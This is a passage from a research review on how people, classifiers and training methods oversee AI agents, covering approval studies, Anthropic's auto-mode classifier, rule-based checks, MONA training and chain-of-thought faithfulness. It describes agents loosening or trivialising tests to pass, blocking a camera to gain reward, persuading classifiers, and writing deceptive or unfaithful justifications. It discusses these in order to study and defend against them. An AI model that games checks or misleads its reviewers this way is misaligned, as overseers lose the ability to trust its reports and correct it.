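People did much better in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), which recruited 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the tasks they had set, and seven were overreach, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6 per cent of the overreach and allowed 94.1 per cent of the necessary actions.

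Several differences could explain why these participants caught so much more than Anthropic's testers. Yan's prompts described each action and its consequences in plain language. There were only 18 prompts, and more than a third deserved suspicion. Anthropic's testers had to notice one bad command among many ordinary ones.

Yan's definition of overreach was also partly subjective. When participants approved every action themselves, 88 per cent let the assistant make an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, but few people would consider that a failure of oversight.

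Yan tested two ways to reduce the number of prompts. In one, a language model screened the actions and flagged ten for the participant to review, including all seven cases of overreach. Participants still approved 46.1 per cent of the overreach.

In the other arrangement, participants wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which left most decisions for later, and then approved two-thirds of the overreach that came up. This arrangement blocked only about 40 per cent of overreach, yet participants felt just as much in control as those in the other groups. The study doesn't explain why they approved so much.

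### A reviewer that ignores the agent's explanation

Anthropic's classifier now makes a large share of these decisions. By November 2026, interactive Claude Code sessions on every subscription started by default in auto mode, which uses the classifier, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an early version of the system. An action passes through the following steps:

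1. The software allows actions that only read information and most edits to files inside the project without consulting the classifier.
2. For other actions, it gives the classifier the user's messages and the agent's actions. It removes the agent's own messages, its descriptions of commands, and the results that tools returned.
3. A fast first stage decides whether to block the action, with instructions to err on the side of blocking.
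4. If it decides to block, a second stage examines the same information again, this time reasoning in writing, and makes the final decision.
5. If the second stage also blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and can look for a safer route. After three refusals in a row or twenty in a session, the software turns to a person.

Under the first step, the repair agent could loosen the test without review, because the test file is part of the project. Anthropic reasons that people can inspect and undo such edits later. The system is designed to prevent serious damage and would miss many exploits.

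Anthropic removes the agent's prose because the agent might persuade the classifier to make a bad decision, for example by claiming that the user had "implicitly approved" an action earlier. It wants the classifier to "judge what the agent did, not what the agent said". It also leaves out tool results because an attacker can plant instructions in a web page or file.

This is almost the reverse of a justification requirement. The classifier still assesses whether an action is acceptable, but it does so based on the user's request and the action itself.

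Anthropic compared this design with two alternatives. When the classifier also received the agent's messages and the tool results, it performed worse on a set of overeager actions, in which the agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user would approve. Anthropic suggests that a shorter record is easier to read and leaves less room for the agent's framing. But it added the messages and the tool results together, so the whole decline could have come from the tool results or the extra length rather than from what the agent wrote.

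The other alternative, which gave the classifier only the agent's actions, missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for. The classifier needs evidence of permission to decide sensibly, but that evidence also makes it more likely to approve an action.

The classifier's mistakes follow the same pattern. It missed 17 per cent of 52 real overeager actions by Claude Code at Anthropic. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had consented to. For example, one user asked the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, and the classifier wrongly treated this as permission to overwrite the shared version history.

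With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9 to 30 per cent. The cases also came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so they leave out dangerous actions that nobody noticed.

The classifier wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic employees' agents. Its first stage alone would have blocked 8.5 per cent of them, but it missed only 6.6 per cent of the overeager actions. The second stage removes most of the false alarms but lets more overeager actions through. It reasons in writing and also follows a less cautious instruction, so its leniency can't be attributed to reasoning alone.

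*Evaluation Theater* also finds that an agent's account can mislead its judge. An automated check on whether agents had addressed all the evidence gave perfect marks both to 144 sound changes of verdict and to 49 changes made under manipulation.

However, judges that ignore the agent's account can misjudge whether it had authority to act. *Same Action, Different Justification* tested automated judges on pairs of cases in which the agent took an identical action but had authority for it in only one. Judges that saw only the action did well when the user's intent was visible. They failed almost completely when the answer depended on how far one party had delegated its authority to another, or on whether anyone could verify the chain of approvals. In the verification cases, they mostly erred by allowing too much.

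The coding team could run into the same problem. An edit that changes the expected total from 10.01 to 10.00 is acceptable if the specification has changed and the test agent has agreed, but a reviewer can't tell from the edit whether either happened. The reviewer needs to know how the repair agent arrived at the edit, ideally from records that agent can't write, such as the history of the specification. The repair agent could then use its justification to direct the reviewer to the right record, and the reviewer would rely on the record as evidence instead of the justification.

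### Do explanations help people catch mistakes?

A justification might help a reader find a flaw, or might just make them more willing to agree. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) tested this with 1,626 participants and an AI system about as accurate as they were. Participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. Some saw only the AI's recommendation and its confidence, while others also saw an explanation.

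People were more accurate when they worked with the AI, but adding explanations brought no significant improvement over showing only its recommendation and confidence on any of the three tasks. On beer reviews, people alone were right 82 per cent of the time and the AI alone 84 per cent. With the AI's recommendation and confidence, people were right 89 per cent of the time, compared with 88 per cent when they also saw an explanation of the recommended answer.

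Overall, explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether or not it was right. On beer reviews and law questions, this improved accuracy when the AI was right and reduced it when the AI was wrong, so the effects largely cancelled out. Book reviews were an exception, perhaps because most people could spot the AI's errors there without help.

The explanations for the law questions come closest to a written justification, since those for the review tasks were mostly highlighted words. One of the researchers wrote a short argument for each possible answer to the law questions, including the wrong ones. Participants therefore sometimes read a competent argument for a wrong answer, much as a reviewer would if the repair agent wrote that the test was too strict.

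Bansal and colleagues also showed people the case for the second most likely answer when the AI was unsure. People then followed the AI's uncertain recommendations less often, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly. Doubting a recommendation isn't enough if the reviewer can't work out the right answer. The participants learned after every question whether they had been right, feedback that people who review agents seldom get.

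*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied plans for everyday tasks such as paying a credit card bill or booking a flight. An agent drafted a plan for each of six tasks and then carried it out in a simulation. Three of the plans were sound and three had flaws. Of the 248 participants, some could edit the plans, some could correct the agent's actions as it worked, some could do both and some neither.

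Among participants who saw the plans but couldn't edit them, an average of 87 per cent trusted the flawed plans, the same average as for the sound plans. One participant reported leaving most plans alone because "they looked fine".

Letting people edit the plans gave mixed results. One flawed plan put two currency transactions into a single step, although the agent could carry out only one action per step. The task always failed when the plan was left unedited, but succeeded 10 to 13 per cent of the time when people could edit it. However, editing also lowered the average quality of the sound plans from 5 to between 4.3 and 4.8 on a five-point scale.

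Supervising the actions helped somewhat more consistently, though it made a significant difference on only one task. On that task, the agent often chose a trip that didn't match the user's request, and participants who could intervene in that choice raised the success rate from 6 to 23 per cent without changing the plan. Of the 717 cases with a high-quality plan, 235 still ended in a wrong result, which is another reason to check what an agent does after a reviewer approves its plan.

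The agent ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo, already an old model at the time, so its failure rate is weak evidence about current agents. Its plans also listed steps without justifying them, so the experiment tests whether people can spot a bad plan, but not whether a justification would have helped them.

More recent studies use more capable agents and find similar problems. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of an agent that works in a web browser, each with 12 people. In the first, one participant read the agent's log and believed its record of three items in a shopping cart, when there were only two.

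In the second study, participants judged finished answers using different summaries of the agent's work. They identified 39 per cent of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65 per cent with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the process seemed reasonable. The tasks differed between summaries, so the comparison is only suggestive.

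The researchers then built a new display around requirements and assumptions. Participants found errors faster with it, but their accuracy didn't improve meaningfully. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks with an agent that produced correct code, code that visibly failed, or code that passed the available checks despite a defect. Participants readily noticed the visible failures but often missed the hidden defects while remaining highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, and others found evidence of the defect but misread it.

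This makes the repair agent's exploit especially dangerous, because loosening the test removes the failure that would have prompted the reviewer to look more closely.

If the company still wants a written justification, these results support using one that reviewers can check, not one that merely sounds sensible. The repair agent could quote the relevant line of the specification, list the files it will change, and state what it has assumed or failed to verify. But this would make mistakes easier to find only if the agent wrote it honestly and the reviewer checked it.

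### Checking the change instead of the account

Software can check compliance with some norms. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) studied agents that handle customer requests for a simulated airline. The agents had instructions on when to allow cancellations and other changes, but the booking software carried out any properly formatted request, even if airline policy forbade it.

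In 78 per cent of the failures of GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, the booking database ended up wrong but no tool reported an error. An agent could cancel a non-refundable booking and tell the customer that everything had gone well, and a manager who relied on its report would see no sign of a problem.

Reddy and colleagues added four small programs that examined each proposed change before it took effect. One looked up the fare, the time of booking, the insurance and any flights already taken, then blocked cancellations that broke the rules. When a change was blocked, the agent was told why and could try something else. None of the programs used a language model or read the agent's explanation.

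With these checks, the agent's success rate rose from 29.6 to 42.0 per cent across 50 tasks, and the improvement was almost the same when the researchers repeated the experiment. GPT-5.2, a much stronger model, improved from 61.2 to 71.6 per cent in a single experiment.

The checks were particularly useful when the customer lied. In one task, the customer lied to get a forbidden cancellation. Agents with the checks handled it correctly in all 16 attempts, while agents without them did so at most once in 16. The program consulted the database, so the customer's story didn't affect the result of the check.

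The checks varied in accuracy. The cancellation check blocked 161 actions, all correctly, but only 2 of the 42 actions blocked by the baggage check broke the rules. Blocking a bad action also didn't guarantee that the agent would find a good one. On one task, it kept running into the same refusal and never found an acceptable alternative.

The evidence for these checks comes mainly from one simulated airline, where the researchers tested the rules on the same tasks they had used to write them. Similar checks brought no benefit in a retail simulation whose software already enforced its own rules. Some of the benefit may also have come from the reasons given for each refusal rather than from the blocks themselves.

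Asking an agent to check itself may not work as well as using a separate checker. In *VerAct*, Nguyen found that having language models check their own actions reduced performance by 41 per cent, mainly because they confused the order of events or made arithmetic errors. A separate rule-based checker achieved an 80.1 per cent success rate with no violations of the safety rules.

The billing team could write a program that blocks changes to a test unless the specification has changed too. This would stop the repair agent from loosening the test, however well the agent argued for it. But it would also block corrections to a faulty test. Like making the test files read-only, it wouldn't catch code written for a single invoice, so somebody would still have to judge the solution itself.

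### Ten thousand actions

Suppose that an agent proposes 10,000 actions, of which 50 are dangerous and 9,950 are harmless. A reviewer can make two kinds of mistake, letting a dangerous action through (a miss) or blocking a harmless one (a false alarm). The expected numbers are

misses = 50 × miss rate

false alarms = 9,950 × false alarm rate

The following table applies the rates from the studies above. The expected numbers of misses are averages, so they need not be whole.

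| Reviewer | Misses | False alarms | Source of the two rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional tester, average | 43.2 | About 299 | Different tests |
| Professional tester after 50 prompts | 47.5 | About 299 | Different tests |
| Person supervising the simulated day | 20.2 | 587 | Same test |
| Classifier, judged on planted commands | 5.5 | 40 | Different tests |
| Classifier, judged on real overeager actions | 8.5 | 40 | Same evaluation, separate sets of actions |
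| Classifier's first stage alone | 3.3 | 846 | Same evaluation, separate sets of actions |

Only the simulated day provides both rates from the same people in the same test. Anthropic did not report how often its testers refused harmless commands, so their false-alarm figure is based on the 3 per cent of prompts that ordinary Claude Code users rejected. Some of those rejections were probably justified, and in other cases the users may have changed their minds. The classifier's 40 false alarms come from the earlier evaluation on employees' actions, even in the row based on planted commands.

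The airline checks are missing because Reddy and colleagues report how many blocks were correct, but not what share of all violations the checks caught. Plan approval is also missing, because a 39 per cent rejection rate does not show how many dangerous plans people would catch.

Because dangerous actions are rare, even a low false alarm rate can make a large share of refusals wrong. At its error rates in the earlier evaluation, the full classifier would block about 41 dangerous actions and 40 harmless ones, so roughly half of its refusals would be correct. The first stage alone would block about five more dangerous actions but also more than 800 more harmless ones, so only about one refusal in twenty would be correct. An agent or person dealing with those refusals would soon have reason to distrust them.

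Adding a person to review everything the classifier allows might achieve little. In Anthropic's test, the classifier missed 116 planted commands, and the testers caught only 6 of those. Blocking every command that either the classifier or the testers caught would have raised the total blocked from 937 to 943.

Having a person review only the classifier's refusals would cut the work to about 80 decisions, but it could also undo much of the protection. In Yan's study, people approved 46.1 per cent of the overreach that the automated reviewer had flagged. At that rate, about 19 of the 41 dangerous actions blocked here would go ahead, and total misses would rise from 8.5 to nearly 28. Yan's cases were mostly milder than deleting a database, so people might be stricter with actions that severe.

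## Advance approval and multi-step exploits

Reviewers can also miss an exploit because no single action in it looks wrong. Suppose the repair agent from the billing example has to write its own tests before it fixes the software. It writes ten, all for invoices that come to a whole number of cents, and leaves the rounding unchanged. Every test states the correct total and passes, but invoices with fractions of a cent are still wrong.

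An agent that writes easy tests and then faulty code that passes them is using a multi-step exploit, which works only when two or more steps are combined. Easy tests would do little harm if the code were right, and a good test would catch the faulty code. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind training method that stops rewarding such exploits even if no reviewer ever recognises them. The method relies on advance approval, the rating a reviewer gives an action before seeing its outcome.

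### Why training finds plans that nobody understands

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent tries things, and a high reward at the end of a task makes the earlier actions that led to it more likely, even if nobody understands why they helped. If an agent happens to write an easier test and its code then passes, training makes it more likely to write easy tests in the future.

When a coding agent proposes a strange plan that scores well, a reviewer may be unable to tell whether it is a discovery or an exploit, because the agent's reward only approximates what its developers want. Go is different because its rules define winning exactly, so a strange move that wins is a good move. In 2016, for example, the Go-playing program AlphaGo made a move against the champion Lee Sedol that top players at first took for a blunder but that turned out to be brilliant.

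Developers usually look for exploits and then stop rewarding them. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on two language models, describes regular audits of the agents' work during training. An automated grader cancelled the reward for confirmed exploits, which stayed below 2 per cent of attempts throughout. In *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026), coding agents searched a project's version history for the reference solution. This is easy to recognise as cheating once somebody looks, but an audit can't confirm exploits that the auditor doesn't understand.

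### The two objectives

Let *r*ₜ be the reward at step *t* of a task. Ordinary training pushes the agent towards the action with the highest expected value of

*r*ₜ + *γr*ₜ₊₁ + *γ*²*r*ₜ₊₂ + …

and so on to the last step. The discount factor *γ*, a number from 0 to 1, sets how much later rewards count. MONA leaves out all the later rewards and adds the advance approval, *A*ₜ:

*r*ₜ + *A*ₜ

MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The optimisation is myopic, or short-sighted, because the agent earns nothing at each step for what happens later, while the approval is non-myopic because the reviewer considers how the action will help with the rest of the task. An agent can still learn a long plan, provided that each step makes sense to the reviewer. The approval can come from a hand-written formula, but it must not depend on the action's actual consequences.

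An agent has an incentive to control something if it could get a higher score by influencing it directly. Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent in ordinary training has this incentive for every state and reward from the current step to the end of the task, while a MONA agent has it only for the immediate reward, the approval and the immediate result of its action. A MONA agent therefore gains nothing at the current step by making a later step easier to cheat on, but it could gain by misleading the reviewer.

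The theorem concerns what training rewards, and a trained model does not always do what was rewarded. It might pursue an exploit because of tendencies it acquired elsewhere. A step that sets up an exploit might also look useful for another reason, in which case the reviewer would approve it.

### A worked case

Suppose the repair agent writes tests and then code. In the invented rewards below, thorough and trivial tests get the same score for correctness. The agent's code passes all of the trivial tests but only some of the thorough ones. Later rewards count in full, so *γ* is 1.

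| | Thorough tests | Trivial tests |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate reward for correct tests | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Later reward for the code | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Advance approval of the tests | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Ordinary training: tests plus code | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| MONA at step one: tests plus approval | 1.5 | 1.0 |

Ordinary training favours the trivial tests, while MONA favours the thorough ones. At step two, MONA rewards code that passes whatever tests the agent has already written. If those tests are thorough, fixing the rounding is an honest way to increase the reward.

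This comparison includes the approval only under MONA. If ordinary training included it too, the thorough tests would win by 2.1 to 2.0, but only because the approval of 0.5 is larger than the extra 0.4 that trivial tests gain later. With an approval of 0.3, ordinary training would again favour the trivial tests, by 2.0 to 1.9, while MONA would still favour the thorough ones, by 1.3 to 1.0.

Under MONA, even a slight preference among reviewers for the better tests is enough to steer the agent toward them. This helps when reviewers find a set of tests a little odd but don't suspect an exploit. If they have no preference, the two options tie, and the agent's choice depends on what it already tends to do.

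### Agents that wrote their own tests

Farquhar and colleagues tried this with Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model. It received short programming problems in plain English, wrote ten tests for each, and then wrote code. Another copy of the model scored the tests for validity and correctness, with no instruction to check how much of the problem they covered. The code's reward was the share of the agent's own tests it passed, minus a penalty for length.

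The researchers trained ten agents with each method and gave both groups the same rewards. The only important difference was whether the reward for the code also strengthened the choice of tests. They measured true performance by running the finished code on high-quality tests that played no part in the reward.

Ordinary training produced a high measured reward but poor true performance. MONA led to better code despite a lower measured reward, so a developer who saw only the training scores would have picked the wrong agent.

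The exploit developed during training. After 300 to 400 steps, both kinds of agent wrote reasonable code, but their tests differed. On a problem that involved capitalising the first and last letter of each word, the ordinary agent tested only single words and an empty string, while the MONA agent also tested whole sentences. By about 500 steps, the ordinary agent repeated one trivial test ten times. On a number-sorting problem, it tested only the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which is already in order, and wrote a program that returned its input unchanged, while the MONA agent's program sorted the list.

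Rating each step separately did not prevent this. The ordinary agents received the same rating for their tests, but training added it to the reward for the code, which had ten times the weight. Under MONA, the reward for the code did not count toward training the first step.

However, the approval may have helped more than the researchers intended. In *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, Filan (2025) asked Lindner, who worked on MONA, why its agents didn't write trivial tests, which could be just as correct as thorough ones. Lindner replied that the model scoring the tests probably also gave higher scores to more comprehensive ones, and that this was probably the main reason. The researchers had not tried scoring tests for correctness alone. Lindner argued that the scorer was still a fair stand-in for a person who can't judge tests perfectly but finds ten identical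 ones strange.

The setting was also artificial. Gemini could already solve such problems, so to leave room for improvement in training, the researchers told it that it was a bad programmer and should write incorrect solutions. They believe this affected learning in subtle ways. Lindner told Filan that more realistic demonstrations were the follow-up work the team most wanted.

### An agent that could block the camera

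A second experiment tested longer plans in a simulated four-by-four grid containing an agent, two boxes and a hole. The researchers wanted the agent to push one box into the hole, and a camera ended the task when it detected a box going in. But the agent earned a point for every box in the hole, so it could score more by blocking the camera's view with one box and then getting both into the hole.

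The measured reward was about 1 for the intended behaviour and 2 for the exploit, before a small penalty for each move. Under the researchers' own standard, the first box added a point and the second subtracted one, so the exploit's true score was about 0.

To set the advance approval, the researchers trained a separate, well-behaved agent and calculated how much reward it could expect to collect after each possible move. That agent would push in only one box, so blocking the camera didn't help it and earned no extra approval.

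*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports figures from data that Farquhar and colleagues released for a version of the experiment with neural networks. The ordinary agent used the exploit in 91.5 per cent of cases and behaved as intended in 7.7 per cent. The MONA agent never used the exploit and behaved as intended in 99.9 per cent of cases. Farquhar and colleagues also started MONA training with an agent that always blocked the camera, and it unlearned the exploit. MONA can therefore remove an exploit that an agent has already learned, as well as keep an agent from discovering one.

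In another version, the researchers varied how many steps ahead the training took into account, from one (MONA) to the full 50. Longer horizons made the exploit more common because the agent could connect blocking the camera with the second box.

They then added random errors to the approval, since a real reviewer would not have a perfect agent to consult. Agents with noisy approval had to look further ahead to do the task at all, but they could still do it without exploiting the camera at horizons that Lindner put at roughly 5 to 15 steps. Agents with no approval also needed a longer horizon, yet they avoided the exploit better than agents with very noisy approval. This suggests that ignoring later rewards is what prevents the exploit, and that approval mainly makes agents competent at the task.

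Random errors are a mild test, because a reviewer who consistently overrated a move that set up an exploit would be more dangerous. Lindner regards it as an open question how often reviewers would make such mistakes.

Heath replaced the ideal approval with ratings from simple trained classifiers, which are closer to what a developer would have. The best run produced no exploits, but the agent behaved as intended only 11.9 per cent of the time. This is weak evidence of safety because, as Heath points out, an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to cheat. Training also lasted only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, so longer training could have either made the agent competent or brought back the exploit.

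### When approval depends on the outcome

In a loan-decision task, MONA also stopped a model from passing along forbidden information without a monitor detecting it, but the exploit returned when the researchers based approval on how well a frozen model completed the task.

The worked case shows why such approval fails. Suppose the reviewer has another model write code for the proposed tests and uses the resulting score as the approval. Thorough tests then earn 1.0 plus 0.6, and trivial ones earn 1.0 plus 1.0. The trivial tests again earn more, because these totals are the same as in ordinary training.

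A forecast of the outcome can have a similar effect. Farquhar and colleagues consider a reviewer who consults a prediction market, where people bet on what will happen. Traders might work out that a plan will score well because it cheats, and bet on it. The reviewer would see a promising forecast and approve the plan without knowing why the traders favoured it.

Filan argued that this is still dangerous when a reviewer foresees an exploit's high score but not the cheating. A reviewer who can't foresee the high score has no reason to approve the first step, and one who sees the whole exploit will refuse. Lindner agreed that prediction markets could create this problem but thought it less likely when a person thinks a plan through. None of the experiments used human reviewers, so they don't settle the question.

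Reviewers would be safest approving an action only if it would help them finish the task themselves, but this keeps the agent's abilities close to their own. Farquhar and colleagues expect that reviewers should often instead judge how useful the action would be if the agent continued the task, without seeing its next steps.

### If the agent can explain itself first

A justification requirement could fit into this scheme. Farquhar and colleagues note that an agent could explain why its action is a good idea before the reviewer rates it. They say this would leave the basic case for MONA intact but "can make single-step reward hacking more likely", meaning exploits that pay off within the step being rated. None of their experiments included such explanations, so this prediction is untested there.

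It follows naturally from their theorem, though. A MONA agent has an incentive to control the approval, and it can use an explanation to do so.

Suppose the repair agent submits its trivial tests with the note, "These ten invoices cover every case our customers meet." A reviewer who believes this might give an approval of 0.8. An honest note for the thorough tests would admit that those tests leave out refunds, and the approval might stay at 0.5. The trivial tests would now earn 1.8 at the first step and the thorough ones 1.5. MONA would train the agent to write trivial tests and defend them with that note, even though the later reward for the code would still not affect the training of that step.

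Existing training methods show similar effects. Lindner told Filan that training chatbots on people's ratings of single replies is in a sense already MONA. This training is known to produce sycophancy, in which the chatbot tells users what they want to hear. Farquhar and colleagues class sycophancy as a single-step exploit that their method cannot fix. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), which describes models trained to simulate an agent's surroundings, warns that such a model can raise its score from an automated judge by inserting praise of itself into its output, without improving the simulation.

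An explanation could also improve the rating. If the repair agent has found an unusual way to correct the rounding, the reviewer might reject it unless the agent explains how it works. Whether explanations help overall would depend on how easily the reviewer could check them. There is reason for caution, because in Bansal and colleagues' experiments, explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong recommendations.

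Advance approval and justification are different safeguards. Advance approval changes what training rewards, and it works even if the agent gives no justification. A justification helps only if writing it improves the agent's choice or a reader responds to it sensibly.

| What training rewards | The agent gives no explanation | The reviewer reads an explanation before rating |
|---|---|---|
| All later rewards | Multi-step exploits can pay | They can still pay if the explanation satisfies the reviewer |
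| The current step and its approval | Preparing a later exploit earns nothing extra | Preparing one can pay if the explanation wins approval |

In ordinary training, an agent that must justify its tests still gains 0.4 from writing trivial ones, so training also favours any justification that gets them accepted. MONA's approval, by contrast, is a number used in training and doesn't block anything. Once the agent is deployed, someone may still have to review its plans, which can cause approval fatigue.

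A team that wanted both safeguards could have reviewers rate the tests before reading the agent's explanation, and use only that rating in training. The explanation would then have no direct effect on the reward, and reviewers could still use it later to look for mistakes. But the team would lose some good plans that only make sense with an explanation.

### The costs of advance approval

Using MONA means giving up some good plans that reviewers can't understand. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that it could have taught AlphaGo its famous move. Filan, who follows computer Go closely, thought this was a poor example because Lee Sedol and the commentators took the move seriously once they saw it. He also said that people could often appreciate the programs' surprising opening moves by looking about ten moves ahead, in a game that typically lasts about 200. A patient reviewer might therefore reject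 fewer good plans than the example suggests.

MONA doesn't limit an agent to what its reviewer could do alone. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval correctly predicts the reward an expert would go on to collect, a perfectly trained agent will score at least as well as that expert. Lindner made the same point with the example of research proposals, where a good researcher can recognise an excellent idea they couldn't have come up with.

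Single-step exploits still occur whether or not agents explain their plans. In the test-writing experiment, agents sometimes wrote code that listed every tested input with its expected answer, like the billing program that returns 10.01 for one invoice. The researchers discouraged this by penalising long programs.

How much MONA prevents therefore depends on what counts as a step. If the repair agent submitted its tests and code together, the exploit would take a single step and MONA would not prevent it. Lindner suggested choosing the longest step in which the agent could not cause a catastrophe or start something irreversible. For example, a developer might rate an agent's approach after an hour instead of its results after a day.

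Shorter steps need more ratings. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) notes that accurate rewards for individual steps require expertise and careful labelling, and that every extra reward term gives the agent something new to exploit.

Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of 2025, which they thought posed limited risks, and recommended better monitoring and detection of exploits first. They made an exception for developers who cannot tolerate even rare hidden failures and don't trust the monitor to catch them. They expected MONA to become more useful as agents grew more capable and their exploits became harder to detect or correct.

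### Training models to write solutions that others can check

Developers could train models to write explanations that reviewers can check more easily. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues tried this at OpenAI with school mathematics problems in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024). They first trained a model only to get the right answers. It became more accurate, but its solutions grew longer and eventually almost unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate.

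The researchers then trained two models against each other. A large model, the prover, wrote solutions, and a much smaller one, the verifier, judged whether they were correct. The training repeated two stages:

1. The verifier learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, including misleading solutions from earlier rounds.
2. The prover learned two roles. In the helpful role, it earned reward for solutions that were correct and convinced the verifier. In the sneaky role, it earned reward for solutions that were wrong but convincing.

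Over several rounds, the verifier became harder to fool, and people judged the helpful solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, these solutions were as easy to check as those the model wrote before training, and they were correct far more often. The model was still less accurate than the one trained only for correct answers, a loss the researchers call a "legibility tax".

The sneaky solutions also improved, from having several obvious mistakes to being mostly sound except for a subtle flaw. People became worse at spotting them, although this result comes from a pilot study with design problems.

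When the verifier was as large as the prover, it did not become harder to fool, and the prover's solutions were hard for people to check. When the verifier was extremely small, training became unstable.

This method could make explanations more useful to a MONA reviewer, but it depends on knowing the correct answers during training. Without them, the developers could not have told convincing correct solutions from convincing incorrect ones. Applying it to the repair agent would require test suites with known gaps, along with honest and misleading defences of each.

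Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the loss of accuracy in the OpenAI experiment at about 20 percentage points, from 80 to 60 per cent. They tried to avoid this loss by having one model solve the problem and another, the translator, rewrite the solution in a form that a small verifier could check. The solver was right 57.0 per cent of the time and the translator 56.9 per cent, compared with 22.3 per cent for a model trained with a version of the older method.

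That comparison may exaggerate the benefit of dividing the work. Kim and Lee used small models, and they suggest that the older method may have done badly partly because its prover couldn't reason before writing its proof. They also ran no tests with people, so the translated solutions may be no easier for a human reviewer to check.

Neither method trains a model to report how it reached its answer. Kirchner and colleagues define legibility as whether a reader can verify a solution, regardless of how the model reached it. Kim and Lee call a translation faithful if it gives the same final answer as the solver, and theirs did so 99.8 per cent of the time, but its steps could still be entirely different from the solver's.

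## Testing whether the stated reason is the real one

A model's stated motive is harder to check than its solution, which a reviewer can check without knowing how the model reached it. If the repair agent from the billing example writes that it left the test alone out of respect for the test's owner, a reviewer can't confirm or refute that from the code. Researchers test such claims by experiment, usually by changing something and seeing whether the decision and the stated reasons also change.

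Many users of private reasoning assume it is accurate. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that built private reasoning into a model or dataset also treated it as a way to interpret the model.

### Computation, private reasoning and justification

An agent's decision comes from a long series of arithmetic operations inside the model that nobody can read as reasons. The agent's private reasoning and its justification can each misdescribe those operations, and they can also differ from each other.

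A model's private reasoning can fail to match how it actually reached its answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes faithful reasoning as a path from the prompt, through the written reasoning, to the answer. In unfaithful reasoning, the prompt can also influence the answer directly, bypassing the written reasoning. For example, a comment in the test file might push the repair agent towards loosening the test without showing up in anything the agent writes.

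The justification can also differ from the private reasoning, because the agent leaves out or changes something it wrote for itself. Anyone with both texts can find this mismatch by comparing them, but finding a mismatch between the private reasoning and the agent's computation takes an experiment.

Mismatches also differ in how they come about:

| Mismatch | What decided the matter | Private reasoning | Justification to the test agent |
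|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | The specification, plus a warning that someone will audit test files | Mentions both | "I fixed the rounding because the specification requires it." |
| After-the-fact rationalisation | Loosening the test was quickest | Builds a case against the test once the choice is as good as made | "The test is stricter than the specification." |
| Sincere error | A comment by the lead agent | Credits the specification | Credits the specification |
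| Deliberate deception | Loosening the test was quickest | "The code is wrong, but I will blame the test." | "The test is stricter than the specification." |

These categories overlap, since an agent can rationalise a choice without any sign that it is trying to mislead. The same false sentence appears in two rows of the table, so the justification alone can't show whether the agent is being deceptive. Showing deception requires evidence that the agent had the true reason available and chose to write something else.

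A mistaken reason can also be faithful. If the repair agent misreads the specification as allowing a ten-cent tolerance and loosens the test for that reason, its justification is wrong about the software but accurately states why the agent loosened the test.

A faithful reason may also not be plausible, meaning convincing to a reader, as with the repair agent's honest defence of loosening the test. In *FaithCoT-Bench*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) had two experts label private reasoning from four language models. The experts judged the reasoning unfaithful for 185 of 790 correct answers and faithful for 189 of 393 wrong ones, so a correct answer is limited evidence of an honest account. They could look only for visible signs, such as skipped steps or one-sided explanations, so they would probably have missed a well-written rationalisation.

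### Planting a hint

In the most common test of faithfulness, researchers introduce something to influence the model's answer and check whether the model mentions it. Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023 in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes how they biased models towards particular answers, using methods such as attributing an answer to an authority or arranging the answers to example questions in a pattern. The biases changed the models' answers, but the models' written reasoning did not mention the biases.

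Young's own version works as follows:

1. The model answers a multiple-choice question without a hint.
2. It answers the same question with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as "A Stanford professor who is an expert in [subject] believes the answer is" followed by a letter.
3. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the researcher counts the hint as having influenced it.
4. A classifier checks whether the private reasoning acknowledges the hint. The faithfulness rate is the share of influenced answers for which it does.

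In 2025 Chen and colleagues applied this kind of test to two reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. According to Anthropic's summary, Claude mentioned the hints it used 25 per cent of the time and R1 39 per cent. When the hint came from apparently unauthorised access to a system, the rates were 41 per cent for Claude and 19 per cent for R1. Reasoning that left out a hint the model had used was substantially longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it, so the models weren't leaving hints out to save space.

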